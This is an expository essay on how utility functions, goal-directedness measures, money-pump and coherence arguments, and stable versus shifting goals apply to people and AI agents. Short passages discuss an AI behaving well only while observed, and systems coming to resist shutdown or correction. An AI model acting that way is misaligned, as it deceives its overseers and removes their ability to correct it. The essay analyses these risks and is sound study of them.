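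The first part of this result is a theorem, but it holds only for reasonable programming languages. In an unreasonable one, the right explanation could have the code "0" and all the others could be very long. The claim that the right explanation is longer than the degenerate ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people disagree about which choices are irrational and sometimes change their minds when somebody argues with them.

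Choosing between the three explanations matters a great deal for helping Nora, though not for predicting her choices, which are the same under all three. A machine that accepted the second explanation would bring her water. A machine that is unsure of her rewards has no safe option. Suppose it must choose one of two actions for her, and the true rewards could be 1 and −1 in either order. If it picks an action, her reward may be 2 lower than with the other. If it tosses a coin, her reward is on average 1 lower than with the better action, and no method guarantees a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever a machine does, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

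People regularly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they didn't get from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people usually get what they want when the choice is easy and they have time to think. This would rule out the interpretation that Nora hates cocoa. It would help less with John at forty, who says he would much rather have had his life with Alex than the one with Beth. One modeller could say that he now values the life with Alex more, and another that he is still indifferent and overrates whatever he is used to. Both interpretations fit everything he says and does, but they imply different advice for anyone choosing a college for someone like him.

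### Agents and devices

If a utility function always exists, we can ask instead how much it helps us predict behaviour. This idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the idea into a calculation by comparing the description of a system as an agent, which pursues a goal, with its description as a device, which reacts to inputs by fixed rules. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo would take a huge list of numbers to describe as a device, but its description as an agent trying to win at Go is short. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

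Let D be the average probability that the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and let G be the same for the agent descriptions. If we start out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, then by Bayes' rule

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four balloons. A device chooses its next move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some chance of a wrong move at each step. The scores below are −ln D and −ln G, so a lower score means a better explanation.

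| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

If the scores differ by x, the odds are eˣ to one. For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the odds are therefore about 940 to one that it is an agent. The triangle that wanders is still very probably an agent, because its balloon would be very hard to reach by accident.

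In another run the triangle heads for one balloon, then turns round and goes to another. The device description scores 64.5 and an agent with one fixed goal scores 92.1, so the device description fits better. But an agent whose goal may change along the way scores 30.3, which favours it over the device by odds of hundreds of trillions to one. So an agent with unstable goals can be far easier to predict as an agent than as a device, provided that the model allows the goal to change.

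Each change of goal lengthens the model's description of the triangle's behaviour. The model assumes that the chance of a change at step t is 1/(t + 1), so describing a switch among four goals takes about ln(t + 1) + ln 4 nats, or 4.4 at step 20. Describing a move as a random choice among four directions takes ln 4 nats, or about 1.4. If the triangle changed its goal more often than about every three steps, describing its moves as random would be shorter. The model also doesn't include what causes the goal to change, so it can't predict the next change. A contextual utility function could, if we knew what in the triangle's surroundings triggered the change.

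### A goal that flips with a light

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that can take such a trigger into account. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares how well we predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it pursues a utility function U with how well we predict them by guessing at random. For a single decision d among n options, made after an observation s, the prediction is

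π(d | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d, s]),

and the measure is

MEG = max over β of E[log π(d | s)] − log(1/n).

The number β stands for how reliably the agent pursues U. At β = 0 the predicted agent chooses at random, and when β is large it nearly always takes the best option. Because we choose the β that predicts best, an agent doesn't have to be perfect to count as goal-directed, and multiplying U by ten doesn't affect the result.

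Suppose a mouse smells whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of the mouse's choice gives the cheese a probability of 80%, so the average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that went away from the cheese 80% of the time would also get 0.19, but with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such a mouse a negative score, to distinguish seeking cheese from avoiding it. But like any measure based on behaviour, the signed score couldn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse mouse, which hates cheese and always chooses badly.

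Now suppose a robot goes to the left end of a corridor when a light is red and to the right end when it is green, and each colour is equally likely. If U depends only on where the robot ends up, our prediction has to be the same for both colours. The best prediction gives each end a probability of one half, so the robot's MEG is 0, the lowest possible score. If U depends on both the end and the colour, we can predict every move, and the robot's MEG is 0.69, the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues likewise let U depend on the instruction when an agent takes instructions, because MEG would otherwise understate its goal-directedness.

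A tester who didn't notice the light could also be misled in the other direction. If the light were red 80% of the time, a fixed goal of going left would score 0.19, as much as the mouse's goal of getting cheese. That score would change if the light were red more or less often. MacDermott and colleagues warn about this problem in general, since MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the mix of situations the agent meets.

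However, with two colours and two moves there are four deterministic policies, and each of them, including always going left, scores 0.69 for some function of the colour and the end of the corridor reached. In such a small world the move determines the end reached, so rewarding an end amounts to rewarding a move, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They avoid this triviality by letting us measure goals in terms of variables that exclude the actions.

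We need a larger world to learn much from the light. Suppose there are five squares between the two ends, and the robot can start on any of them and moves one square at a time. It has one decision to make for each square and colour, ten in all, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies. Only four of these always take it to the same end for a given colour, wherever it starts. If we see the robot do that, we can replace the list of ten moves with four utilities, one for each combination of colour and end, and use them to predict what it will do in a corridor of fifty squares.

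An experiment with a small simulated grid shows the same dependence on difficulty. MacDermott and colleagues had agents cross the grid to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff, then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The agents' MEG for the official goal fell as it became easier to reach, because more policies did well at it and success was weaker evidence of trying. MEG stayed high when the researchers instead used a small neural network to find a utility function that fitted the agents' behaviour. This was because the agents went to the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the official goal did.

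### Later work

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none. Every route is equally good, so its search looks no different from random wandering. MEG would give any mouse in that maze a score of 0, so the score is no evidence that this one doesn't want cheese. A harder problem is how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin.

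The robot has the same problem, because we don't know whether it responds only to red light or to any warm colour. We could test this with an orange light, but there will always be another distinction that we haven't tested. I agree with Rajcic and Søgaard that the result depends on the modeller's choice of variables, but this is less damaging than they suggest, because the measures' inventors acknowledge it too. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. A modeller who wants to predict the robot in the corridor can accept this dependence.

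Rajcic and Søgaard's other main objection is about agents that affect one another. If one mouse sees another turn away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be reasoning about it in the same way. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two alternatives to MEG. Everitt and colleagues test an agent's abilities, work out how well it could do a task with them, and compare this with what it does. This helps to distinguish an agent that doesn't want the cheese from one that can't find it. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity, using networks with sparse training signals as examples of goal-directed ones.

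*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a reason to examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour. As AI systems become more capable, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence that they have the goals their designers intended, because a system with other goals may behave well when that is useful to it. In the corridor example, the robot might go to the left end only while somebody is watching. Its utility function would then have to include the observer, and a tester who is always in the room couldn't find out what the robot does when nobody is there.

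## Paying to trade in a circle, and what inconsistent preferences cost

An agent can lose by having inconsistent preferences, even though outsiders may be unable to tell what it wants. The usual illustration is the money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it with what it had at the start and less money. The argument about advanced AI that Shah answered with his example of a twitching robot depends on such losses.

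### Three slices and a penny

Suppose Nora likes mushroom pizza better than onion, onion better than pineapple, and pineapple better than mushroom, and would pay several pennies to swap a slice for one she prefers. She has a mushroom slice. For a penny, a trader lets her swap it for pineapple. For another penny he swaps the pineapple for onion, and for a third he swaps the onion for mushroom. Nora now has a mushroom slice again and is three pennies poorer, and the trader can start over.

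This only works if Nora doesn't look ahead. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson requires the victim to know the whole series of offers in advance, since losing money to somebody who knows more than you doesn't show that you are irrational. If Nora knows the offers, she can reason backwards from the last one, which is called backward induction. If she had the onion slice, she would pay to swap it for mushroom. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with mushroom and three pennies down, while refusing it would leave her with pineapple and one penny down. She prefers the pineapple, so she refuses the offer and keeps a slice she likes better than the one she started with.

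Gustafsson gets round this by asking for the money first. The trader offers to go away for a penny. If Nora refuses, he will offer her onion for her mushroom slice, and if she refuses that too, he will offer pineapple. These swaps are free. Working backwards, Nora reasons as follows:

| Offer | What she expects from each answer | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Third: pineapple for mushroom | Pineapple or mushroom | Pineapple |
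| Second: onion for mushroom | Onion now, or pineapple from the third offer | Onion |
| First: a penny to end the offers | Mushroom less a penny, or onion from the second offer | Pay the penny |

She pays a penny for a slice she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers, even though she looked ahead and followed her preferences at every step. If her preferences don't change when both options come with a little extra money, Gustafsson can lengthen the series of offers until she pays more than $1,000,000.

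Two of his assumptions matter for agents whose goals shift. The first is that Nora's preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last. The second is that at each offer she considers only what she can still get and ignores anything she has already turned down.

### Buying hungry and selling full

Otto's preferences do change between trades. A sandwich is worth $4 to him when he is hungry and 50 cents when he is full. At eleven each morning a trader sells him one for $3. Before he eats it, his office provides a free lunch, and once he is full he sells the sandwich back for $1. The trader has his sandwich again and Otto has lost $2, which adds up to $10 over a working week.

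A fixed contextual utility function represents Otto's preferences, and both trades follow from it, so having such a function doesn't protect him from the loss. But he can stop the loss in several ways.

He could remember what he paid for a sandwich and never sell it for less. He would then put Monday's sandwich in the fridge and not need to buy one on Tuesday. He could also use foresight, because if he knows at eleven that lunch is coming, he can see that he would be paying $2 to hold a wrapped sandwich for an hour. If he knows this and still can't resist when he is hungry, he can make a binding plan, such as leaving his wallet at home. With these remedies, the sandwich is still worth $4 to him before lunch and 50 cents after it, but he takes account of one state when he acts in the other.

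A loss of this kind isn't always a mistake. Suppose the office cancels lunch on 80% of days, and Otto then eats his sandwich. At eleven, buying it is worth 0.8 × $4 + 0.2 × $1 = $3.40 to him, so he should pay the $3 even though he will sometimes sell at a loss. Katja Grace points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that an airline hasn't money-pumped a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and later pays to fly home, since she may have wanted to spend time in Paris.

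Under Gustafsson's conditions, Otto hasn't been money-pumped, because his preference between the sandwich and the money reversed between the trades. To show that he is inconsistent, we need a preference that he holds throughout. He probably has one about whole days. Whether hungry or full, he would rather have a day with lunch and no trades than the same day with $2 less. If his ranking of whole days also changed with his appetite, hungry Otto and full Otto would disagree about what counts as a loss, and they would need something like a bargain.

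### What the losses are supposed to prove

The argument from money pumps to utility functions is known as the coherence argument. Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets it out like this:

1. There are theorems to the effect that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
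3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. For example, paying a penny for a slice you could have kept is dominated by keeping it.

Thornley argues that no theorem supports the first premise. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Jeffrey don't mention losses. Dutch book arguments show that if an agent's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, somebody can sell it a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But these arguments constrain only beliefs, and an agent whose beliefs obey those laws could still have circular preferences among pizzas. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake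 to a 2007 paper in which Steve Omohundro claims to derive expected utility from the avoidance of losses but overlooks completeness.

A commenter on the post replies that these are obviously theorems about coherence, just as the impossibility theorems about voting are still theorems even though their assumptions can fail. The commenter also doubts that many people believe the strong conclusion, since a very powerful AI could violate the axioms in one tiny way that never matters. Thornley answers that he is denying the weaker claim that every agent without a utility function would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. If he is right, it matters little whether the results are called coherence theorems.

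Without a theorem, the first premise depends on money-pump arguments like Gustafsson's, which need further assumptions. Besides fixed preferences and known offers, Gustafsson assumes that the series of offers is possible, and that preferences are irrational if they would force a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. He says he isn't trying to show that consistent preferences are useful. That is reasonable for a theory of rationality, but a prediction about machines needs more support, because a machine with inconsistent preferences loses nothing if it never meets the trader.

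His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity require complete preferences, though his argument against cycles does not. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. The case for these three conditions therefore depends largely on whether an agent can safely leave some options unranked.

### An agent made of parts

John Wentworth, in *Why Subagents?* (2019), describes agents that do this. Suppose Nora and Otto share a pizza and accept a swap only if both of them gain. We can treat the pair as a single agent with two parts, or subagents. A later post by Wentworth uses these utilities:

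| Pizza | Nora | Otto |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair will trade mushroom for pepperoni. They won't trade mushroom for anchovy, because Nora would be worse off. They won't trade anchovy for either of the others, because Otto would be worse off. What they end up eating therefore depends on which topping they start with and what they are offered.

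No utility function for the pair fits this if we treat a missing preference as a tie. Anchovy would have to be worth the same as mushroom and also the same as pepperoni, which would make mushroom and pepperoni equal.

Nobody can money-pump the pair, though, because each swap leaves both members better off, even after paying for it. A series of swaps that returned them to their original pizza with less money would leave both worse off than at the start. At least one of those swaps would therefore have to make one member worse off, and that member would veto it.

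Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options, although it may need more than two members. For some agents, this is a usefully shorter description than a list of every choice they would make. With ten pizzas, a two-member committee can be described with twenty numbers, which are enough to predict the agent's answer to all ninety possible swaps.

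A committee can also represent an agent whose preferences depend on its history. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, and Boston to New York if he has just come from Philadelphia. We can represent him by splitting New York into two states that look the same from outside. He can't move directly between them, so he never has to rank them. John's two marriages have the same structure. In a financial market, the hidden state is how much wealth each trader has. The market's behaviour depends on how that wealth came to be distributed, so in general no single utility function represents the market, even if nobody can exploit it.

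However, the veto can make the pair miss out on a gain. Suppose they have mushroom, and a trader will offer them anchovy and then, if they accept, pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Nora vetoes the anchovy, so they keep the mushroom.

### A contract between the parts

Wentworth later decided that this drawback undermines his original argument. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the parts would gain by signing a contract that makes the agent as a whole act on a single utility function.

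In the simplest version, Nora promises not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Otto promises not to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Whether both gain depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose that over 100 evenings, they have mushroom and are offered anchovy on 10, have anchovy and are offered pepperoni on 30, and get no offer on the other 60. Nora loses 1 and Otto gains 2 from each mushroom-to-anchovy swap, while Nora gains 2 and Otto loses 1 from each anchovy-to-pepperoni swap.

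| Contract | Nora's expected gain | Otto's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both give up their vetoes | 50 | −10 |
| Nora gives up hers, and Otto gives up his with probability 1/3 | 10 | 10 |

Otto would reject the first contract. Under the second, they draw lots once, when they sign, to decide whether he gives up his veto. On average, 10 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 10 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, while pepperoni replaces 10 mushroom pizzas on average, which both want.

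After the draw, whatever the result, a single utility function can represent the pair. If Otto has given up his veto, pepperoni can have a value of 3, anchovy 2 and mushroom 1. If he has kept it, pepperoni and anchovy can both have a value of 2, provided a utility maximiser may decline to swap things of equal value.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a contract is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and ranks neither against a third. If no options are related in this way, a utility function already represents the agent. They present the argument as a sketch and list several conditions for it:

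- The parts expect the same offers. If Otto thinks anchovy will rarely be on offer, he may reject odds that Nora thinks are fair. They might then use bets or insurance to reach a deal.
- They can make a contract that holds, and negotiations don't break down.
- They ignore the future when they swap pizzas but consider it when they sign. This is odd for two people, but makes sense if a designer or evolution sets an agent's preferences in advance. If the parts also look ahead when they swap, the value of a pizza includes what they can later exchange it for. This value changes with time and with what they learn, so the contract has to be a policy and not a fixed ranking.

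The argument also implies that if a market has no single utility function, its traders are missing out on gains, and someone could earn a fee by arranging the contracts to capture them. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask economists who believe that real markets are like this why they haven't become rich by doing so.

### Remembering what you turned down

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley rejects the argument because it considers only one way for an agent with gaps in its preferences to choose. Under the veto rule, the agent looks at one swap at a time and refuses any that one of its parts dislikes. An agent that planned ahead might not need a contract.

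John's colleges illustrate his own rule. Suppose that at eighteen John can't rank the two colleges, and that adding $500 to either offer wouldn't make him prefer it. College A has offered him a place with a $500 grant. He swaps it for a place at college B, since he doesn't prefer either. He is then offered a place at A without the grant in exchange for his place at B. He doesn't prefer B to that either, so he might accept, and would then have given up $500 for nothing.

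John's preferences don't require him to make either swap, so he can avoid the loss without changing them. Thornley proposes that John never choose an option he ranks below one he has already turned down. Once John has turned down college A with the grant, he won't accept it without the grant, so he stays with B. Otto uses memory in a similar way when he refuses to sell a sandwich for less than he paid.

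Such a rule would be a problem if it sometimes made John act against his preferences. Thornley shows that it doesn't, as long as John's preferences are transitive where he has them, he knows what offers are coming, and he can reason backwards. Suppose the rule excludes A without the grant, and the only alternative is a college C that John likes even less. Then C is also worse than A with the grant, so everything he could get from the first swap is worse than what he already has. He would have foreseen this and refused the first swap.

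Gustafsson objects to any rule of this kind. When John considers the second swap, the grant is gone either way, so it shouldn't affect his choice. A student who had never had the grant would be free to choose either college, and John now has the same options. Gustafsson infers that the mistake lies in the first swap, and uses this to construct a money pump that does force a loss on agents with gaps. Thornley replies that this may be right about rationality, but that the coherence argument is about what advanced agents will do. An agent that can protect itself by remembering what it has refused has a good reason to do so. For predicting behaviour, Thornley has the stronger argument, because Gustafsson's principle would have to describe how the agent actually chooses, and it is easy to build a machine that records what it has refused and uses that record when choosing.

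Sami Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), develops a similar rule and proves more about it. The agent considers whole plans and may pick any acceptable one, unless it is worse than an acceptable plan that was available earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and extends the result to agents that are uncertain what will happen. In the pizza example, the pair would no longer keep the mushroom, because they could plan to swap their way to pepperoni. They might still stop at anchovy, which they don't rank against either of the others. If Nora and Otto are parts of one agent, stopping there is no loss by the agent's own ranking. If they are two people, Nora ends up with her least favourite pizza and would have preferred a contract.

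One worry is that the rule fills in the gaps over time, so that the agent ends up behaving as if its preferences were complete. After John has swapped the grant for a place at college B, he reliably refuses college A, as if he preferred B. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. If the agent doesn't know what choices it will face, the rule can fill in some gaps, but only when new options appear, and Petersen proves a limit on how many. A commenter on Petersen's post objects that this just moves all the filling-in to the first step. Both descriptions seem accurate, because a complete ranking can be used to predict the rest of the mule's walk once it has set off, but not which way it will go first.

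Gaps cause another difficulty when the agent is uncertain which option it is getting. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains John's place at college A and which contains his place at B, and somebody adds $500 to the left one. The left envelope gives him the same chance of each college as the right one, and $500 more. But whichever way the coin landed, the choice is between one college with $500 and the other without it, and he doesn't rank those. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that John must prefer the left envelope. The opposing view is that he needn't, because the right one is certain not to give him anything he likes less than what is in the left. A modeller who knew where John's gaps were would still have to find out which principle he follows.

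The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. If a system doesn't rank being switched off now against being switched off later, a small advantage to staying on needn't lead it to interfere with the switch. Wentworth and Lorell's contract would threaten this plan, because a system that filled in its gaps might come to prefer staying on.

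### Keeping the circle and refusing the last trade

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou goes further in *Disorderly Preferences* (2023), a chapter of her book *Choosing Well*. She argues that preferences that form a cycle can be defended in similar ways to incomplete preferences, and she reinterprets the money pump. Johanna Thoma explains in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them* (2024) that on Andreou's view a rational agent may have cyclic preferences but must sometimes act against them.

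Andreou's main example is the self-torturer, whom Warren Quinn introduced in 1990. A man wears a device that causes pain and has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each time he turns it up by one, he gets a large sum of money and can hardly feel the difference, so he always prefers the next setting to the current one. But he would rather be at 0 with no money than at 1,000 with a fortune and in agony. If he acts on each preference in turn, he will reach 1,000 and wish he had never started.

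In *Instrumental Rationality Revamped* (2023), another chapter, Andreou distinguishes the man's comparisons between settings from his judgements of each setting as terrible, poor, good or great. No single step takes him clearly from one category to the next, but many steps together do. Andreou requires that a series of choices not leave him in a lower category than he could have reached. He should therefore stop at a setting he judges great, even though he prefers the next one up.

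Thoma thinks that he can avoid disaster without these categories by applying a rule about preferences to the whole series of choices. She suggests that he must not end up with a covered option. An option is covered if the agent prefers some other option to it, and also prefers that other option to everything the covered one beats. For Nora, mushroom less a penny is covered by mushroom, because she prefers mushroom without the charge, and it beats onion just as mushroom less a penny does. None of the three slices without a charge is covered. So when the trader asks for a penny to go away, Nora can refuse and then accept the onion slice. She would rather have paid the penny and kept the mushroom, so she has acted against one preference, but she hasn't paid for something she could have had for nothing.

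Thoma gives another reason to let people override their preferences. Nora's preference between two slices is a summary of what she thinks of their taste, texture and price, and she can get the summary wrong. On this view, a modeller may learn more by asking how she feels about salt and sweetness than by recording more of her choices between slices.

A single utility function can also mislead a modeller about the self-torturer. If we see only that he stops at 200, we could give that setting the highest utility. The function would then predict that he would choose 200 over 201 if those were the only two options, but he would choose 201. To predict both choices, we need his preferences between neighbouring settings and the rule he uses to decide when to stop.

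### Whether an inconsistent agent has reason to change

Grace argues that inconsistency creates a pressure towards consistency, which makes some behaviour more likely, though she doesn't claim that the coherence argument proves anything about every agent. The pressure depends on what is happening inside the agent. An outside observer can always find a utility function that fits the agent's behaviour, as Shah did for the twitching robot, but the agent may still be in conflict with itself. Grace gives the example of two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. The other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea, and will probably drive off once the argument is over.

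Grace's more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the original membership offered. The program might just like agreeing to things. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and to save money, and weights these aims differently in different comparisons, it is wasting money it cares about. Grace expects a program that corrects this to settle on a steady exchange rate between money and gym access, rather than an elaborate wish for those three transactions. It would then pursue its aims with less waste, so she expects consistency to make agents more goal-directed on average.

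It is hard to explain why the program, or Nora, has reason to change. Nora lost three pennies, but she considered each of her three swaps worth more than the penny she paid for it. Someone who tells her to reform is appealing to her preference for a mushroom slice over the same slice with three pennies less. Her preferences between the slices support every trade she made, and nothing has shown why they should give way to that one. If they did, she could remove the cycle by reversing any one of them, just as there were three ways to break Maurice's, and her existing preferences don't determine which one to reverse.

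Grace raises this doubt herself in a footnote, where she says she isn't sure that a truly incoherent creature should want to reform by its own lights, but guesses that in practice such creatures often do. Dohmen and Gerasimou's lottery experiment gives her guess some support, since practice alone made people's choices more consistent. But many people still broke the axioms at the end, and Grace admits that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution haven't made people coherent. Andreou's work suggests that even an agent that wants to avoid losses may change only its behaviour. If Nora dislikes losing pennies, she can refuse to pay the trader and keep her circular tastes.

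Grace's other two sources of pressure don't depend on what the agent thinks of itself. Designers and selection processes may favour consistent agents, and consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones. The owner of the gym program has a reason to fix it, whether or not the program has a reason to fix itself. Grace doesn't try to estimate how strong these pressures are, and the question remains open.

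She also grants that they needn't remove the effects of context. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days isn't incoherent, and faces no obvious internal pressure to change. A trader could sell it a red ball every Tuesday and buy it back every Wednesday, at a profit of five blue balls a week. But the agent could stop this by remembering on Tuesday what happens on Wednesday, while still valuing red balls more on Tuesdays. Its owner might still object. If he would never give more than twelve blue balls for a red one, he has a reason to change the agent's Tuesday values even if no trader ever appears.

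## The woman who becomes a werewolf, and whether shifting goals become fixed

An agent that values red balls more highly on Tuesdays could do so for ever without being incoherent. Yet many people who write about advanced AI assume that a capable system will have one final goal, something it wants for its own sake, and that this goal will never change. The blogger nostalgebraist questioned this assumption in a 2022 post, *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*.

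The system nostalgebraist describes has many skills, such as playing chess, planning and guessing what people are thinking, each with its own subgoal. It relies on these skills for everything it does, because a final goal such as making paperclips contains no information about how to win at chess. An outermost loop, or wrapper, chooses which skill to use to serve the final goal. Nothing the system learns can change that goal.

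People don't seem to work like this. They reason and plan in every area of life, yet their goals often change, and they often welcome the change. nostalgebraist therefore doubts that a capable machine needs a wrapper. Whether it needs one matters for safety, because a wrapper would make the machine resist anyone who tried to correct a mistaken goal, when it might otherwise be open to persuasion.

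### Alice and the full moon

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, replied that goals may start out unstable and become stable later. He thinks this is also what Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to start the field, usually has in mind. On this view, a system that changes through training or by modifying itself will tend towards more stable goals, because stable goals give it more influence over what happens.

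Bensinger's example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. The human and the wolf want very different things. As soon as she can, the human will want to chain up the wolf, cure herself, or change what the wolf wants. Alternatively, the two could agree to merge into a single agent with a compromise goal. Both would prefer this to a struggle in which one keeps turning a switch on and the other keeps turning it off.

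Suppose Alice keeps sheep, and the wolf likes to eat them. If they fight, she spends the month building fences and the wolf spends its night tearing them down. If they compromise, she leaves some meat in the forest and the wolf leaves the sheep alone. The human's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Wolf compromises | Wolf fights |
|---|---|---|
| Human compromises | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| Human fights | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

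The woman and the wolf both do better if they both compromise than if they both fight. But the woman gets more by fighting whatever the wolf does. She gets 9 instead of 6 if the wolf compromises, and 3 instead of 0 if it fights. The wolf is in the same position, so each has a reason to break an agreement to compromise, and they need some way to make it hold.

The woman and the wolf can have a reason to keep their agreement because the full moon returns every month. Suppose each would respond to a breach by fighting every month from then on. Whoever breaks the agreement then gets 9 that month and 3 every month afterwards, while keeping it gives each of them 6 every month. Keeping it is better for both if each values a payoff next month at more than half of the same payoff this month. Bensinger's merger would work even without repetition, because it would leave no separate wolf to break the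 agreement.

The terms depend on who can restrain whom. The human has about four weeks to build a cage before the wolf appears. Suppose she has an 80% chance of building one that works, which would give her 9 and the wolf 0. Otherwise they fight and get 3 each. Her expected payoff is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8, so she would rather build the cage than accept 6. The wolf's expected payoff is only 0.6. If they can divide the gains so that she gets 8 and the wolf gets 4, both should agree.

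Alice doesn't need to start with a stable goal. Each of her two selves would like her to have one, but they disagree about which. Her case is like Nora and Otto's contract over pizza, except that her two selves are never present at the same time.

However, the goal that the human and the wolf settle on may still depend on the moon. Under the compromise, Alice tends sheep for most of the month and hunts in the forest for one night. A fixed contextual utility function can represent this, with the moon as the context, though someone watching her would still see her wants change. The argument therefore gives her a reason to end the conflict between her two sets of wants, but not to want the same thing every night. If the human cared only about her days and the wolf only about its nights in the forest, and neither interfered with the other, they would have no reason to compromise.

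### Ulysses at the mast

Economists have studied conflicts like Alice's since 1955, when Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* showed that a person may abandon a plan just because time has passed. Suppose Otto values a sum of money by dividing it by 1 + 0.2t, where t is the number of days he has to wait. He prefers $110 in 31 days, which is worth 110 ÷ 7.2 = 15.3 to him, to $100 in 30 days, which is worth 100 ÷ 7 = 14.3. But on the thirtieth day, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 91.7, so he takes the $100. If each extra day of waiting reduced the value by the same proportion, as in the discounted sums that designers of machines use, he would never change his mind in this way.

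Otto's rule for discounting never changes, so we can predict his reversal from a fixed function of the sum and the delay. Even so, he will not carry out the plan he now prefers. Strotz compared people in this position to Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens but knew that their song would make him steer towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax.

There are several ways to deal with such a conflict. Suppose there is a party on the night of the full moon, and Alice plans her evening at noon. She would most like to go and then leave before moonrise. But she will start to change at dusk, and then she will want to stay.

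| Alice's evening | Value to her at noon |
|---|---|
| Goes to the party and leaves before moonrise | 8 |
| Goes, and has a friend drag her home at dusk | 7 |
| Locks herself in the cellar | 4 |
| Goes to the party and bites the guests | 0 |

A naive chooser makes the plan she likes best and assumes she will follow it. A naive Alice goes to the party, stays, and gets 0. A sophisticated chooser works out what she will want later and picks the best plan she will actually carry out. A sophisticated Alice gets 7 if her friend is free, and otherwise stays in the cellar and gets 4. In a theory the philosopher Edward McClennen developed in 1990, a resolute chooser sticks to a plan because she has adopted it, even when she would now prefer something else. A resolute Alice leaves at dusk and gets 8.

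Bensinger's argument works only if Alice is at least sophisticated. She has no reason to build a cage unless she foresees becoming a wolf. With that foresight, she can build one whether or not the wolf understands anything. A compromise requires more, because each self must foresee what the other will do and care about what happens while the other is in charge. They also need either a way to bind themselves or the resolve to keep an agreement when they would gain by breaking it.

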